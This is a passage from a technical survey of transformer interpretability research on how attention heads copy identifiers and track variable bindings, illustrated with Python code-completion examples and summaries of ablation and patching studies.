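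On Gemma-3-27B, LOCOS did worse than choosing heads by attention alone. Removing its top 20 heads left a score of 0.369, compared with 0.118 for 20 heads chosen by attention. Gema and colleagues suspected that LOCOS was misjudging heads whose output later layers transform, so they tried a learned correction for those layers. The correction closed much of the gap when they removed many heads, but chose less damaging heads when they removed only a few. They could not fully explain the result.

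This weakness matters for circuits with several steps. In the docstring circuit, LOCOS should detect the argument movers, which write `size` directly. It would probably miss head 1.4, which writes `label` so that later heads can find `size`. When Gema and colleagues ranked heads by activation patching, which takes later layers into account, the top ten shared only two heads with the LOCOS top ten in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B. The LOCOS heads clearly matter as a group, but each one may not be important by itself.

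Removing these heads also hurt ordinary needle tests in five of the six models, though less, so they are not a separate class of non-literal heads. The contexts were fairly short, between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens, so these experiments tested understanding more than distance. Benchmarks for repository-level completion test whether models use definitions in other files, but a LOCOS test on code would also have to mark which tokens count as the needle. This is easy for a single definition but harder when the evidence is spread across a class, its parent class and an import.

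### How position encoding affects distance

A head can copy a distant name only if its attention reaches that far, and some models are designed so that it doesn't. The first version of Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model limited each layer's attention to a window of recent tokens, and according to Wu and colleagues it failed the needle test. A later version with full attention passed, though it may have differed in other ways too.

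Other models make distance expensive. In a scheme called ALiBi, a head subtracts a penalty from each match score in proportion to the distance:

$$s_{mn} = q_m k_n^{\top} - l_h\,(m-n)$$

Here $m$ is the current position, $n$ the earlier one, and $l_h$ a slope that differs between heads. With a slope of 0.004, a definition 1,000 tokens back loses 4 points, which a good match can offset. With a slope of 0.25, it loses 250 points, so the head effectively can't attend to it. Tang and colleagues could therefore estimate the range of each head in such models from its weights, without running any tests.

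Most current open models use *rotary position embeddings* (RoPE) instead. A head treats the numbers in its queries and keys as pairs and rotates each pair by an angle that grows with the token's position. The contribution of pair $i$ to the match score is then

$$|q_i|\,|k_i|\,\cos\!\left(\delta_i + (m-n)\,\theta^{-2i/d_h}\right)$$

where $\delta_i$ is the angle between the two pairs before rotation, $d_h$ is the width of the head and $\theta$ is a constant called the base. OLMo-2 has heads of width 128 and a base of 500,000. Its fastest pair makes a full turn about every six tokens, so the contribution of even a perfect match swings between positive and negative as the distance changes. Over 4,096 tokens, its slowest pair turns by only about 0.6 degrees. A match in that pair counts for nearly the same whether the definition is on the previous line or at the top of the file.

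One would therefore expect retrieval heads to rely on the slow pairs, and Bayram tested this, building on earlier experiments by Chiang and Yogatama. The needle was a passphrase of five random letters and digits, hidden in text from old books. In the 30 strongest retrieval heads of OLMo-2, Bayram set some of the 128 dimensions to zero and measured how often the model still reproduced the passphrase from 4,096 tokens of context:

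| Dimensions zeroed in each head | Slowest dimensions | Random dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 16 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 32 | 0.18 | 0.98 |
| 48 | 0.12 | 0.87 |
| 64 | 0.07 | 0.38 |

Even the fastest of the 32 slowest dimensions turns by only about 12 degrees over this distance. Zeroing the 16 fastest dimensions had no effect, and neither did zeroing the 16 slowest in other heads of the same layers. Zeroing the 16 slowest in the retrieval heads also barely changed the model's predictions on ordinary text, so for OLMo-2 the effect was quite specific to retrieval.

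The effect was larger but less specific in Qwen2.5-7B. Zeroing the 16 slowest dimensions there cut recall to 0.31 and raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, by about 10%. The effect had the same direction in all five models Bayram tested this way, but its size depended heavily on how many retrieval heads the intervention covered and how Bayram had identified them. Two identification methods agreed on fewer than a quarter of the heads in Qwen2.5-7B.

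Developers often extend a model's context by raising the base, which makes most of the pairs rotate more slowly. Bayram found no sign that this prevents retrieval heads from forming. Llama 2, with a base of 10,000, had 42 retrieval heads, and Llama 3.1, with a base of 500,000, had 47. The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the base's effect.

The slow pairs let a head match a definition thousands of tokens away, but they may create a different problem in code because they hardly change over a few hundred tokens. If a file defines `get_short_name` in two classes 500 tokens apart, even the fastest of those 32 dimensions differ by only about 1.5 degrees between the two definitions. A head that relied on them could barely distinguish the methods by position, so it would have to use information about each class in the residual stream.

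## Repeated prefixes and names of several tokens, 2025–2026

The basic induction rule is to copy whatever followed the current token last time. Real identifiers complicate this in two ways. A prefix such as `self.` may have been followed by thirty different attributes in one file, and a name such as `get_short_name` takes several tokens to write. Nearly all the evidence on how models handle these problems comes from random tokens and English text.

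### One prefix, several continuations

In Python, code inside a class uses `self` to refer to the current object. In this constructed class, the cursor is after the last dot:

```python
class Controller:
    def __init__(self, config):
        self.config = config
        self.owner = None
        self.retries = 3

    def reset(self):
        self.owner = None
        self.
```

The next token should probably be `retries`, because `self.retries` came after `self.owner = None` in `__init__`. A head that matches only the dot has four earlier continuations to copy from: `config`, `owner`, `retries` and `owner` again. If it spreads its attention evenly, `owner` gets half and `retries` only a quarter. A head that attends to the latest match also copies `owner`, and one that attends to the earliest copies `config`. Matching `self` as well doesn't help, since `self` comes before every dot. To single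 out `retries`, the match has to reach back to `None`, which makes it four tokens long if the tokenizer treats the line break and the indentation as one token.

Induction heads in the same model can follow different rules. Saanum and Schulz (2025), in *Not all induction heads are created equal*, repeated a phrase from *Richard III* seven times and looked at the induction heads in layer 15 of Qwen2.5-1.5B. One head attended mostly to the latest repetition, another to the first, and another about equally to all of them. When the researchers scrambled the tokens of the third repetition, two heads almost stopped attending to it, so these heads were using more than the current token. The study reports attention patterns but not how much each head affects the model's predictions.

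### Matching several tokens at once

*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* proposes how induction heads use the wider context. The researchers built sequences in which a single preceding token is never enough to predict the next one. They took eight random tokens, put them in four different orders, repeated each order eight times, and shuffled the resulting 32 blocks. A token can have up to four successors, and the right one depends on which order the current block follows.

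Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters learned to predict these sequences from the prompt alone. Some induction heads, mainly in later layers, came to attend to successors from matching blocks, while those in earlier layers attended to successors from any block.

Previous-token heads working in series could give the later heads the information they need. As in the basic circuit, a previous-token head with OV matrix $P$ changes the stream at position $j$ from $e_j$ to $e_j + e_{j-1}P$. Suppose a later layer has another previous-token head, with OV matrix $R$. It reads the stream at $j-1$, which by now also holds a record of the token before that, and adds

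$$(e_{j-1} + e_{j-2}P)\,R = e_{j-1}R + e_{j-2}PR$$

to the stream at $j$. Position $j$ now holds a record of the two preceding tokens, and each further head of this kind can reach one token further back. In the `self.` example, four such heads could record the dot, `self`, the line break and `None` at the position of `retries`. The stream at the final dot could hold the same sequence, and an induction head could match the two.

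To find heads that carry such information, the researchers trained a *linear probe* (a simple classifier) on each head's output, averaged over a block, to predict whether the block followed the same order as the one before it. For several heads, the probe was more than 90% accurate on new data, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers called these *context-matching heads*. One of them, head 13.4 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, attends from every token to the one before it, while head 14.8 attends to several preceding tokens.

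The probe tests for less information than an induction head needs, because a head can register that two neighbouring blocks match without registering which of the four orders they follow. The ablations are more informative. Without head 13.4, an induction head in the next layer still attended mostly to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current one, but it could barely pick them from the right kind of block. Presumably another head still provided information about the one preceding token.

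The researchers then ablated every head with a probe accuracy above 85%. The models' predictions became much less accurate, and their induction heads chose the wrong blocks more often. Ablating the same number of other heads had a much smaller effect. The result held in four more models with up to 3 billion parameters. But some of the ablated heads were probably ordinary previous-token heads, which even the simplest induction needs, so part of the effect may be unrelated to the wider context.

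The only test on natural text used English sentences. In one, the writer visits San Antonio and San Francisco, then says that seeing the Alamo made them realise how much they liked "San". A late induction head attended more to "Antonio" than to "Francisco", while an early one attended about equally to both. The average over 32 such prompts showed the same pattern. The clue is the meaning of "Alamo", which a model can learn in training, rather than a repeated run of tokens. Code completion needs both kinds of clue. An exact match is enough to find `retries` in the `reset` method above, but in a new method called `count_attempts`, the only clue is the meaning of the method's name.

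### Early and late matches

When the preceding tokens don't determine which match to copy from, a head may still favour some matches because of their position. In *Beyond Semantics*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2025) put the same random token at several points in a prompt, with ten other random tokens after each occurrence, and repeated it once more at the end. They averaged the results over about 5,000 prompts to reduce the effect of the particular tokens chosen. All seven models gave extra probability to the tokens that had followed the repeated one, but they differed in which occurrence they favoured. Mistral favoured late occurrences. Falcon-Mamba, which is not a transformer, favoured early ones, and Gemma's preference moved from the middle towards the end as the number of repetitions grew.

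Their second experiment is closer to code. The prompt contained five groups of three tokens, with 200 random tokens between groups. The middle token was the same in every group, and the first and last tokens were unique to each. `log.info` and `zkfc_ugi.get` have this structure, with the dot as the shared token. The prompt ended with the first two tokens of one group. In most cases the extra token of context outweighed position, and the transformers gave the highest probability to that group's last token.

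The last tokens of the other four groups also gained some probability, which suggests that the shared token was still producing false matches. When Bajaj and colleagues ablated the heads with the highest induction scores, the models often spread their probability more evenly over the five candidates. Ablating 50 or 100 random heads sometimes disturbed the predictions too. Position also still affected retrieval, which the researchers describe as weakest in the middle of the prompt, although they also report that Llama, Mistral and Qwen generally did better on later groups.

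The preference for early items may come partly from reading in one direction. *Lost in the Middle* (2025) reports that a left-to-right recurrent network trained to recall lists tended to start with the first item, while T5, a transformer that reads its input in both directions, did not. The docstring circuit instead preferred the latest of several matches. Neither preference would help in the `self.` example, where `retries` is neither the first continuation nor the last.

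### Heads that work against copying

Many repeated tokens are poor guesses, and some heads lower their scores. An experiment with a different purpose gave a hint of this. In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) gave models a random list of 500 common English words, repeated one word from the middle, and measured the probability of the word that had followed it. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, ablating the 100 heads with the highest induction scores cut this probability from 0.17% to 0.03%. Ablating 100 heads chosen at random from those with low induction scores raised it to 0.27%. Random ablation raised the probability in seven of the eight model versions tested. The probabilities and the changes are small, but the increases would make sense if some of the removed heads normally suppress copying.

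McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, had already traced a head that does this. Head 10.7 in GPT-2 small is one of the two heads that lowered the correct name's score in the indirect-object circuit. In ordinary web text it works in three steps:

1. Earlier parts of the model predict a token that has already appeared. After "All's fair in love and", for instance, they predict "love".
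2. The head attends to the earlier "love".
3. The head lowers the logit for "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

Unlike an induction head's query, this head's query depends on the token the model is about to predict. McDougall and colleagues checked this from the weights by using each token's unembedding vector as the query, and the best match was that same token for 95.7% of the vocabulary. Attending to a token also put it among the ten tokens whose logits fell most in 84.7% of cases. When they removed everything the head does except these steps, the remainder accounted for 76.9% of its direct effect on the model's predictions.

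*Copy suppression* also helps explain why disabling the three name movers in GPT-2 small reduced the model's performance so little. With those heads disabled, nothing copies the name, so the suppressing heads no longer have anything to suppress. McDougall and colleagues found that this accounted for 39% of the compensation for the loss.

In code, a head like this could offset a model's tendency to repeat `log.info` where the programmer wants `log.warning`. Suppose induction heads leave the logit for `info` one point above the logit for `warning`, making `info` 2.7 times as probable. If a suppressing head lowers the logit for `info` by two points, `warning` becomes 2.7 times as probable instead. But the same head would make the prediction worse if the programmer wanted `info` again. The researchers could not say exactly when the head acts or how strongly, and they did not test it on code.

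### Where long copies go wrong

A model that copies a long passage must repeatedly choose among earlier matches. Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Born a Transformer*, tested how well models do this when tokens repeat. They started from a theory about which tasks a transformer can learn on short inputs and still perform on longer ones. The theory predicts that a transformer can do this for finding what followed the first occurrence of a token, but not the last, and for copying text in which every token is different, but not text with repeats.

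The researchers trained GPT-2 on each task with inputs of up to 100 tokens and tested it on inputs of 101 to 200. The model was perfect on the tasks that are learnable according to the theory and made errors on the others. This result is unwelcome for code, where the last occurrence is often the relevant one.

Large models without this special training followed the theory less closely. Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models with up to 70 billion parameters copied strings of up to 50 letters and digits almost perfectly, even when characters repeated. But they did poorly when asked for the character next to the first or last occurrence of a repeated character. They were consistently better at giving the character after a match than the one before it.

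Veitsman and colleagues tested copying on longer passages, asking models to reproduce about 500 tokens of randomised Lorem Ipsum, a Latin-like filler text. In the nearly correct copies, almost every error began at a token that had more than one possible successor. Some errors grew into long insertions from which the model never recovered. The same models copied passages from recent research papers perfectly, presumably because meaning and grammar help determine which token comes next.

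In one of the study's practical tests, the researchers gave models a list of commit hashes, the strings of letters and digits that the version-control system Git uses to label changes, and asked for them in the original or the reverse order. Llama 3 models gave the original order almost perfectly but made more errors in reverse, and the Qwen models could not do the task. This tests the copying of meaningless strings, but not of names in source code. The researchers warn that similar errors in variable and function names could cause bugs, but they did not test this.

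### Two routes for copying a name

If a model copies `get_short_name` piece by piece and gets each of the three pieces right 95% of the time, it gets the whole name right only 86% of the time. If the file also contains `get_short_path`, the name becomes ambiguous partway through, because `_short` has two possible continuations.

Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, argue that models have a second way to copy. Alongside the usual token-level induction heads, they found *concept-level induction heads*, which carry a whole word or name. To detect them, they used activation patching. Take "waxwing", which a tokenizer may split into `w`, `ax` and `wing`:

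1. The original prompt contains a run of random tokens followed by "waxwing", then the same random tokens again followed by `w`.
2. In the changed prompt, other random tokens replace the whole first half, so there is no "waxwing" to copy.
3. The researchers take one head's output at the last random token, just before the final `w`, and insert it into the run on the changed prompt.
4. They measure how much this raises the probability of `ax` at the next position.

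A head that copies only the next token would help to predict `w`. If its output also helps to predict `ax` one step later, it has probably carried more of the word. With $c_1$ and $c_2$ for the first two tokens of a word, the score of head $h$ is the average over many words of

$$P(c_2 \mid \text{output of } h \text{ inserted}) - P(c_2 \mid \text{changed prompt})$$

For token-level heads, the researchers replaced the word with random tokens and measured the probability of the very next token.

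They scored the heads of four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using 1,024 names of people and other entities. Few heads ranked high on both scores. When a model was about to copy "windowpane", split into `window`, `p` and `ane`, token-level heads attended to `window` and concept-level heads attended to `ane`, the only one of the three pieces whose residual stream can hold information about the whole word.

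A head could also get a high concept score by copying several tokens at a time, whatever they are. But with strings of random tokens, the largest effects on the second token were at most a third as large as with real names. Single heads had small effects; the top concept-level head in Llama 2 raised the probability of the second token by only about 0.1 percentage points, and the next one by far less.

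The better evidence for two routes comes from ablating many heads together. Feucht and colleagues gave the models a list of ten words followed by a second list to complete, which repeated the words, translated them, or gave synonyms or antonyms. In Llama 2, the results were as follows:

| Task | Without concept-level heads | Without token-level heads |
|---|---|---|
| Copying random tokens | works | fails |
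| Copying English words | works | works |
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | much worse | works |

The models could still copy English words after either ablation, as one would expect if each route can copy them alone. The separation was less clean in OLMo-2, where removing concept-level heads also hurt the copying of random tokens, and in Pythia, where removing token-level heads also hurt translation. The scores cover only the first token of each answer, so they don't measure whether the model finished the word correctly.

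Another experiment supports the idea that concept-level heads carry meaning rather than spelling. The researchers took these heads' outputs as Llama 2 translated a word from Spanish to Italian, and inserted them as it translated a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model often produced the Chinese translation of the Spanish word.

When Feucht and colleagues ablated 32 token-level heads and asked the models to copy an English sentence word for word, the models paraphrased it. Llama 2 kept most of the meaning but changed "comments to his lines" to "comments on his lines" and left out a phrase.

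They also tried this with a short Python loop that collects every second item of `bar` in a list called `foo`. Llama 3 replaced the loop with an equivalent list comprehension, a one-line way to build a list. Llama 2 also wrote a list comprehension, but it invented the names `item` and `sublist` and changed what the code did. Pythia produced `foo = foo.append(foo)`, which is useless. The test used one snippet with very short names, so it shows that models can paraphrase code, but not how they copy a long identifier.

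### What each loss would do to the running example

The name `get_short_name` consists of ordinary words, so both routes could probably copy it. `zkfc_ugi` is closer to the random tokens that depend on token-level heads. If identifiers behave like the words in these experiments, losing each route should cause different errors:

| Heads removed | `zkfc_ugi` | `get_short_name` |
|---|---|---|
| Token-level | a more ordinary name, such as `user`, or a garbled string | a plausible synonym, such as `get_username`, or the same words in another style, such as `getShortName` |
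| Concept-level | still correct if the earlier match is clear | usually correct, but with more risk of switching to `get_short_path` halfway |

These are inferences that no study here tests on identifiers. The synonym would be the most troublesome error, because `zkfc_ugi.get_username()` looks right to a reader but fails when the program runs. A simple test would be to replace `get_short_name` throughout the file with a meaningless name of the same length. Removing token-level heads should cause many more errors on the meaningless name than on the original, while removing concept-level heads should have little effect on the meaningless name.

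It's also uncertain whether a model treats `get_short_name` as one unit. The detection experiment mostly used names of well-known people and things. A model may treat a method name that occurs in thousands of public projects the same way, but it may not do so for a newly invented one.

### What happens before the copy

Copying a name exactly also seems to depend on the tokens between the name and the point of use. In *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B short English prompts, such as one where Orwell is introduced as a friend and the model has to give the friend's name. They blocked all the tokens in between from attending to "Orwell", but let the final position, where the model writes its answer, still attend to it.

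Almost half the time, the model then named the right person in the wrong words, such as "George" for "Orwell" or "J. R. R. Tolkien" for "Tolkien". This resembles the paraphrasing that Feucht and colleagues saw without token-level heads. In two of the five prompts, the model more often gave a wrong name or no name. The late layers attended to the name much less in those prompts, and when He and colleagues restored that attention, the model nearly always identified the right person. Letting the tokens in between attend to the name in just layers 5 and 6 also restored much of the exact copying in these two prompts.

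The tokens in between mostly guide later attention to the name rather than store a copy of it. When the researchers blocked the final position from attending to the name and let it attend only to those tokens, the model almost never produced the name. Descriptions were a partial exception. When "a physicist" followed "Einstein", the model could sometimes recover the name from the description, but "a human" or a wrong profession hardly helped.

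The model transferred the name itself in the second half of its 36 layers, mainly around layer 20 and near the end. When the researchers let only a few consecutive layers read the name, the model never produced it if those layers were in the first half. Feucht and colleagues found their concept-level heads somewhat earlier, in the early to middle layers, but they studied other models and a different task. The layer experiment used only one-token names, so it doesn't show how a model copies the second token of a longer name.

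All the names in these prompts belonged to famous people, and the model has learned other ways to refer to them. Some identifiers also have alternatives, so a model trained on a lot of Hadoop code might write `UserGroupInformation` where the programmer wrote `ugi`. A made-up name like `zkfc_ugi` has no other form in the training data, so the same intervention would more likely produce an unrelated name.

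## Following a variable to its assigned value, 2025

A copying head can reproduce `zkfc_ugi` without any information about what the variable holds. Some completions need that information, as in this constructed file:

```python
primary = LoginUser(config)
backup = Archive(config)
current = primary
label = current.
```

The next token should begin a method of `LoginUser`, such as `get`. The only earlier `current` comes before an equals sign, so an induction head has nothing useful to copy. The model has to *resolve* `current` to the same object as `primary`, which is a `LoginUser`. Researchers use the term *variable binding* for keeping track of which value or object a name refers to. The docstring circuit also looked up one name to find another, but it always took the same number of steps. In a program the number can vary, because one assignment can point to another, and that one to a third.

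The most detailed account comes from a study of a small model trained on synthetic programs. Large models have been tested mostly on prose and random tokens, with a few tests on Python.

### A model trained only on assignments

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, used programs of 17 lines. (This is a different Wu from the one who studied retrieval heads.) Each of the first 16 lines assigns a digit or another variable to a one-letter variable, and the last line asks for a variable's value. Here is a shortened example:

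```
k = 3
m = k
b = 8
q = b
t = m
z = q
#z:
```

The answer is 8, reached through three assignments, or *hops*: `z = q`, `q = b` and `b = 8`. The other lines are distractors.

Equal numbers of training programs required one, two, three and four hops. When a line referred to another variable, the program generator favoured variables at the end of long chains, with a probability proportional to the cube of the chain's length. This made the distractor chains long too, so the model couldn't succeed by picking the longest chain. In early experiments with simpler programs, models had learned shortcuts of this kind.

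The model had 37.8 million parameters, 12 layers with eight heads each, and a residual stream 512 numbers wide. It trained only on 450,000 of these programs, with no English or ordinary code.

Training went through three phases. For the first 800 steps, the model had learned only that the answer is a digit, and it got about 12% of programs right, barely more than the 10% expected from guessing digits at random.

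Accuracy then jumped to 56% because the model had learned to answer with the number on line 1, or sometimes the one on line 2. Line 1 always contains a number, since there is no earlier variable to refer to, and long chains tend to start near the top. When the answer was on line 1, the model was right over 90% of the time. In the example, this shortcut gives 3.

A second jump began around step 14,000 and took accuracy to 99%. By the end of training, at step 105,400, the model solved over 99.9% of unseen programs. Six runs with different random seeds went through the same three phases. The model did about as well when Wu and colleagues held back 10% of the variable-digit combinations, so it had not just memorised pairs like `b = 8`.

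### How the 8 gets from line to line

To trace the value, the researchers changed the number at the start of the chain, for instance from 8 to 5. They then patched activations from the changed program into a run on the original and checked whether the model answered 5. The table uses the example to illustrate their average results for programs with the answer below line 2. Layers and heads are numbered from zero.

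| Where the 8 is | Layers where patching works best | Heads that bring it there |
|---|---|---|
| `8` in `b = 8` | up to 6 | none needed |
| `b` in `q = b` | 7 and 8 | 6.5, and to a lesser extent 7.7 |
| `q` in `z = q` | 8 and 9 | 7.2, 8.3 and 9.4, shared with the next move |
| `z` in the last line | 10 | 7.2, 8.3 and 9.4 |
| the final colon | after 11 | 11.2, 11.3 and 11.7 |

Head 8.3 takes part in two different moves, so the model doesn't have a separate head for each hop.

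Each head also has to attend to the right line. Wu and colleagues found that by layer 6, the residual stream at the token to the right of an equals sign holds both the assigned number and the variable name on its left, in separate sets of dimensions. Swapping only the number dimensions between two programs changed the answer as predicted in 92% of cases, and swapping only the name dimensions did so in 87%.

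Write $n$ for the name part and $v$ for the value part. The stream at `8` in `b = 8` is then roughly $n_b + v_8$, and the chain unfolds like this:

1. At `b` in `q = b`, a head looks for a position with the name part $n_b$. It finds the `8` and copies $v_8$, so the stream here now holds $n_q + v_8$.
2. At `q` in `z = q`, a head looks for $n_q$, finds the position from step 1 and copies $v_8$ again. The stream here now holds $n_z + v_8$.
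3. At `z` in the last line, a head looks for $n_z$ and copies $v_8$.
4. At the colon, heads in the last layer copy $v_8$ from `z` and raise the logit for `8`.

With $e_i$ for the embedding of the current token, the match score is about

$$s_{ij} \approx e_i\,W_Q W_K^{\top}\,n_j^{\top}$$

This is the same kind of matching as in the basic induction circuit, except that the record comes from two tokens back, across the equals sign. The output also differs, because in step 2 the head attends to a `b` but writes an 8, so a retrieval score that counts only exact copies would miss it. The formula is a reconstruction that fits the experiments; the researchers did not derive it from the heads' weights.

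Moving one hop per layer can't fully explain how the model finds the value. Starting at layer 6, this would allow only six moves, but the model also solved programs with up to 13 hops, as long as the answer was below the first two lines. Even with four hops, patching did not trace the value past the second assignment in the chain.

One possible explanation is that some positions hold a pointer instead of a value. While one head fetches the 8 for `q = b`, another could record at `z = q` that `q` stands for `b`, so the next lookup could skip a line. If each round doubled the distance, four rounds would cover 13 hops. The patching experiment changed only the number, so it could not have detected pointers.

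Wu and colleagues also trained linear probes to read every variable's value from the residual stream at the end of each line. The best probe got only 31% of the assigned values right, and they concluded that the model tracks only the bindings it needs. But the question comes after all the assignments, so at `q = b` a left-to-right model has no information about which variable the question will name, and it has to process the distractors in the same way. The probes may have failed because they read the line breaks, while the values are at the tokens after the equals signs, spread over many lines.

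### Why the early-line shortcut survives

The finished model still uses the line-1 shortcut, but the line-2 shortcut faded. When the answer is on line 1 and two or more hops away, the first layers move the number directly to the final colon, well before the chain mechanism starts. Patching the colon at layer 2 changed the model's answer in over 80% of programs with the answer on line 1, at every later stage of training.

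Wu and colleagues describe the chain mechanism as built on top of the shortcut and overriding it when necessary. This makes sense because the shortcut is right whenever the answer is on line 1, and it causes almost no errors once later layers can override it in other programs. At that point, training puts little pressure on the model to remove it.

The shortcut causes errors on unfamiliar programs. The researchers tested lengths from 2 to 25 lines, and accuracy stayed high when the answer was on line 2 or later. When it was on line 1, accuracy dropped sharply for programs shorter than 14 lines or longer than 17. A chain that starts on line 1 is no harder to follow than any other, so the chain mechanism evidently doesn't take over when the shortcut fails. A code model could have a similar weakness, such as favouring the first class that a file imports, and a benchmark where that class is usually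 the right one wouldn't reveal it.

### Binding IDs in prose

The small model uses a variable's name to find its value. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found something different in pretrained models reading English. In their main task, a short text might say that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, and the model had to name the city where one of them lives. They proposed that the model gives Alice and France one tag, or *binding ID*, and Bob and Thailand another, and that it answers a question about Bob by finding the place with Bob's tag.

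The tags appear to be vectors that the model adds to the stream. For person $e$ and country $a$ in pair $k$:

$$x_e \approx f_E(e) + b_E(k) \qquad\qquad x_a \approx f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

If this is right, swapping the tags of the two countries should make the model place Alice in Bangkok. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the tags by averaging over many contexts, then added it at one country and subtracted it at the other. In LLaMA-30B, accuracy fell from at least 99% to at most 3%. Swapping the people's tags as well brought accuracy back to 97% or more. Random vectors of the same length had little effect.

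The tags also work across tasks. Tags taken from a task about coloured shapes gave 71% accuracy on the capitals task with three pairs, where chance is 33%. Feng and Steinhardt found binding IDs in every sufficiently large Pythia and LLaMA model they tested, but they found a different mechanism in one question-answering task.

In the opening example, `primary` and `LoginUser` would share one tag, and `backup` and `Archive` another. Swapping the tags of the two classes should then make the model complete `primary.` with a method of `Archive`. This would be a good test to run on code, but the study used only prose.

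Two or three pairs are also far fewer than the assignments in a typical file. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on lists of up to 20 groups, such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam". They considered three ways a model could find the answer: by the group's place in the list, by the name in the question (*lexical*), or by a direct pointer to the answer (*reflexive*). They patched in activations from a second list, arranged so that each method would give a different answer.

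Position in the list worked well for the first and last groups, but for groups in the middle it determined only about 20% of Gemma 2 2B's answers. Many of the remaining answers came from neighbouring groups. A formula combining all three methods matched the model's probabilities with a similarity of 0.95 out of 1. Position alone scored 0.44, lower than the 0.50 from treating all groups as equally likely.

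An assignment puts the name before the value, the order in which the models relied most on the lexical method. This gives some support to the small model's account, since the lexical method also uses a name to find the item paired with it. In Gemma 2 2B, however, the lexical method weakened as the researchers added up to 10,000 tokens of filler text. If the same happens in code, a model working in a long file might confuse a variable with another assigned a few lines away.

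### Patterns that don't depend on particular names

Python constructors often repeat a name on both sides of an equals sign:

```python
self.config = config
self.owner = owner
self.retries =
```

The next token should be `retries`. An induction head that matches the equals sign would promote `config` or `owner`. The model needs the general rule that the name on the right of the equals sign repeats the one on the left.

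Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied a similar rule with random English tokens in Llama 3 70B. The prompt gave two examples of the pattern ABA or ABB and the first two items of a third, and the model completed it correctly 95% of the time. They found three groups of heads:

- *Symbol abstraction heads*, in early layers, attend from a repeated item to its earlier copy and record that copy's place in the pattern.
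- *Symbolic induction heads*, in the middle layers, use the completed examples to predict which place the next item should repeat.
- *Retrieval heads*, in late layers, find the token in that place in the current example and copy it.

In the constructor, these steps would predict "same as the name on the left" and then supply `retries`. Yang and colleagues identified their retrieval heads by patching short prompts, so these are not necessarily the heads that copy from long contexts.

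Ablating the highest-scoring heads of any of the three groups quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to nearly zero. Ablating low-scoring heads in the same layers had this effect only when almost every head was gone. A head's score for symbolic induction was almost unrelated to its ordinary induction score (correlation 0.13), so selecting heads by their ordinary induction scores would miss most symbolic induction heads. Yang and colleagues also found that the outputs of the first two groups still carried some information about the particular tokens, so the symbols are only approximately abstract.

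In all these accounts, earlier layers attach a label to a value, and later heads use the label to find it. The label is the variable's name in the small model, a tag in the binding-ID account, and a position in a pattern in Llama 3. These accounts don't necessarily conflict, since the tasks differ and Gur-Arieh and colleagues found several methods working together in one model. Only the study of assignments tested chains, and its model learned only that task.

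### Names with meaning, reassignment and scope

Most variable names in real code hint at their values, unlike a name such as `b`. In *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026) tested four pretrained models, including CodeLlama-7B-Python, on 45 short Python functions. They changed either a word in the function's name or comment, such as "even" to "odd", or the code itself, so that the wording and the code disagreed. When the models had to predict the output, accuracy fell by an average of 39.7 percentage points, and up to 49% of the answers followed the misleading words. The researchers kept only functions whose conflict affected at least one of the models, so the average overstates the effect of a typical misleading name.

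Patching showed the conflicting information first at the changed words, then at a few tokens in between, and finally at the end of the prompt. The 8 took a similar route through the small model. But Abdelsalam and colleagues patched the whole residual stream, so they could not tell which heads moved the information.

Models don't depend entirely on names, however. *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (Vasson, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on five pretrained models to detect a variable's role in real code, such as counting steps or keeping the best value so far. Giving the variable a neutral name lowered the probes' ranking score by at most 1.7 percentage points, to about 0.88 out of 1. This is compatible with the previous result, because a neutral name only removes a clue and doesn't add a false one as a misleading name does. The probes were far from reliable, though, since they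 still detected a variable's role in about 70% of cases after edits had removed it.

*From Brewing into Resolution* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of value tracking on a pretrained code model. The study gave Qwen2.5-Coder-7B short Python programs with random identifiers and single-digit answers. The model reached and kept the right answer in 61.1% of programs when a value passed through one function, but in only 2.5% when it passed through three nested functions. Each function could also change the value, so the programs tested arithmetic and branching as well as binding. A probe could first read the right answer at about the same layer in both cases, but with three functions the model's remaining layers were less often able to use it.

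Chen and colleagues also tested reassignment with lines such as `a, b = b, a + 1`, repeated up to four times. The model did better when a loop repeated the line than when the program wrote out every repetition. For programs with two variables, copying the outputs of two late feed-forward networks from the loop version into the written-out version closed 83% of the gap in the correct answer's logit, though it corrected only 13 of 70 wrong answers. Copying one late layer's attention output closed only 11% of the gap. The difference therefore seems to come mostly from how the model processes values after fetching them.

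Reassignment creates a problem for matching by name, because several lines then carry the same label. Taking the latest one often works, but not when a function has its own variable of the same name:

```python
user = primary

def close_backup():
    user = backup
    user.close()

label = user.
```

On the last line, `user` still refers to `primary`, because the assignment inside the function creates a separate local variable. A head that takes the latest match would get `backup`. Chen's programs can't show which rule a model follows, because no two variables in them share a name. A simple test would be to rename the inner `user` to `other` throughout the function. The renaming doesn't change what the last line means, so if it strongly shifts the logit difference between a method of `LoginUser` and one of `Archive`, the model is probably following the latest match instead of the scope.

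## Tests on full-size code models and on altered training, 2025–2026

Most of the circuits described so far were found in small models or with short prompts written for the experiment. To learn how much ordinary code completion depends on copying heads, researchers would have to disable those heads in a full-size code model while it fills in names in real files. No one appears to have done exactly this. One study disabled heads on real Java code without first identifying which ones copy. Two other studies altered training so that models developed fewer induction heads, but ran few or no tests on code.

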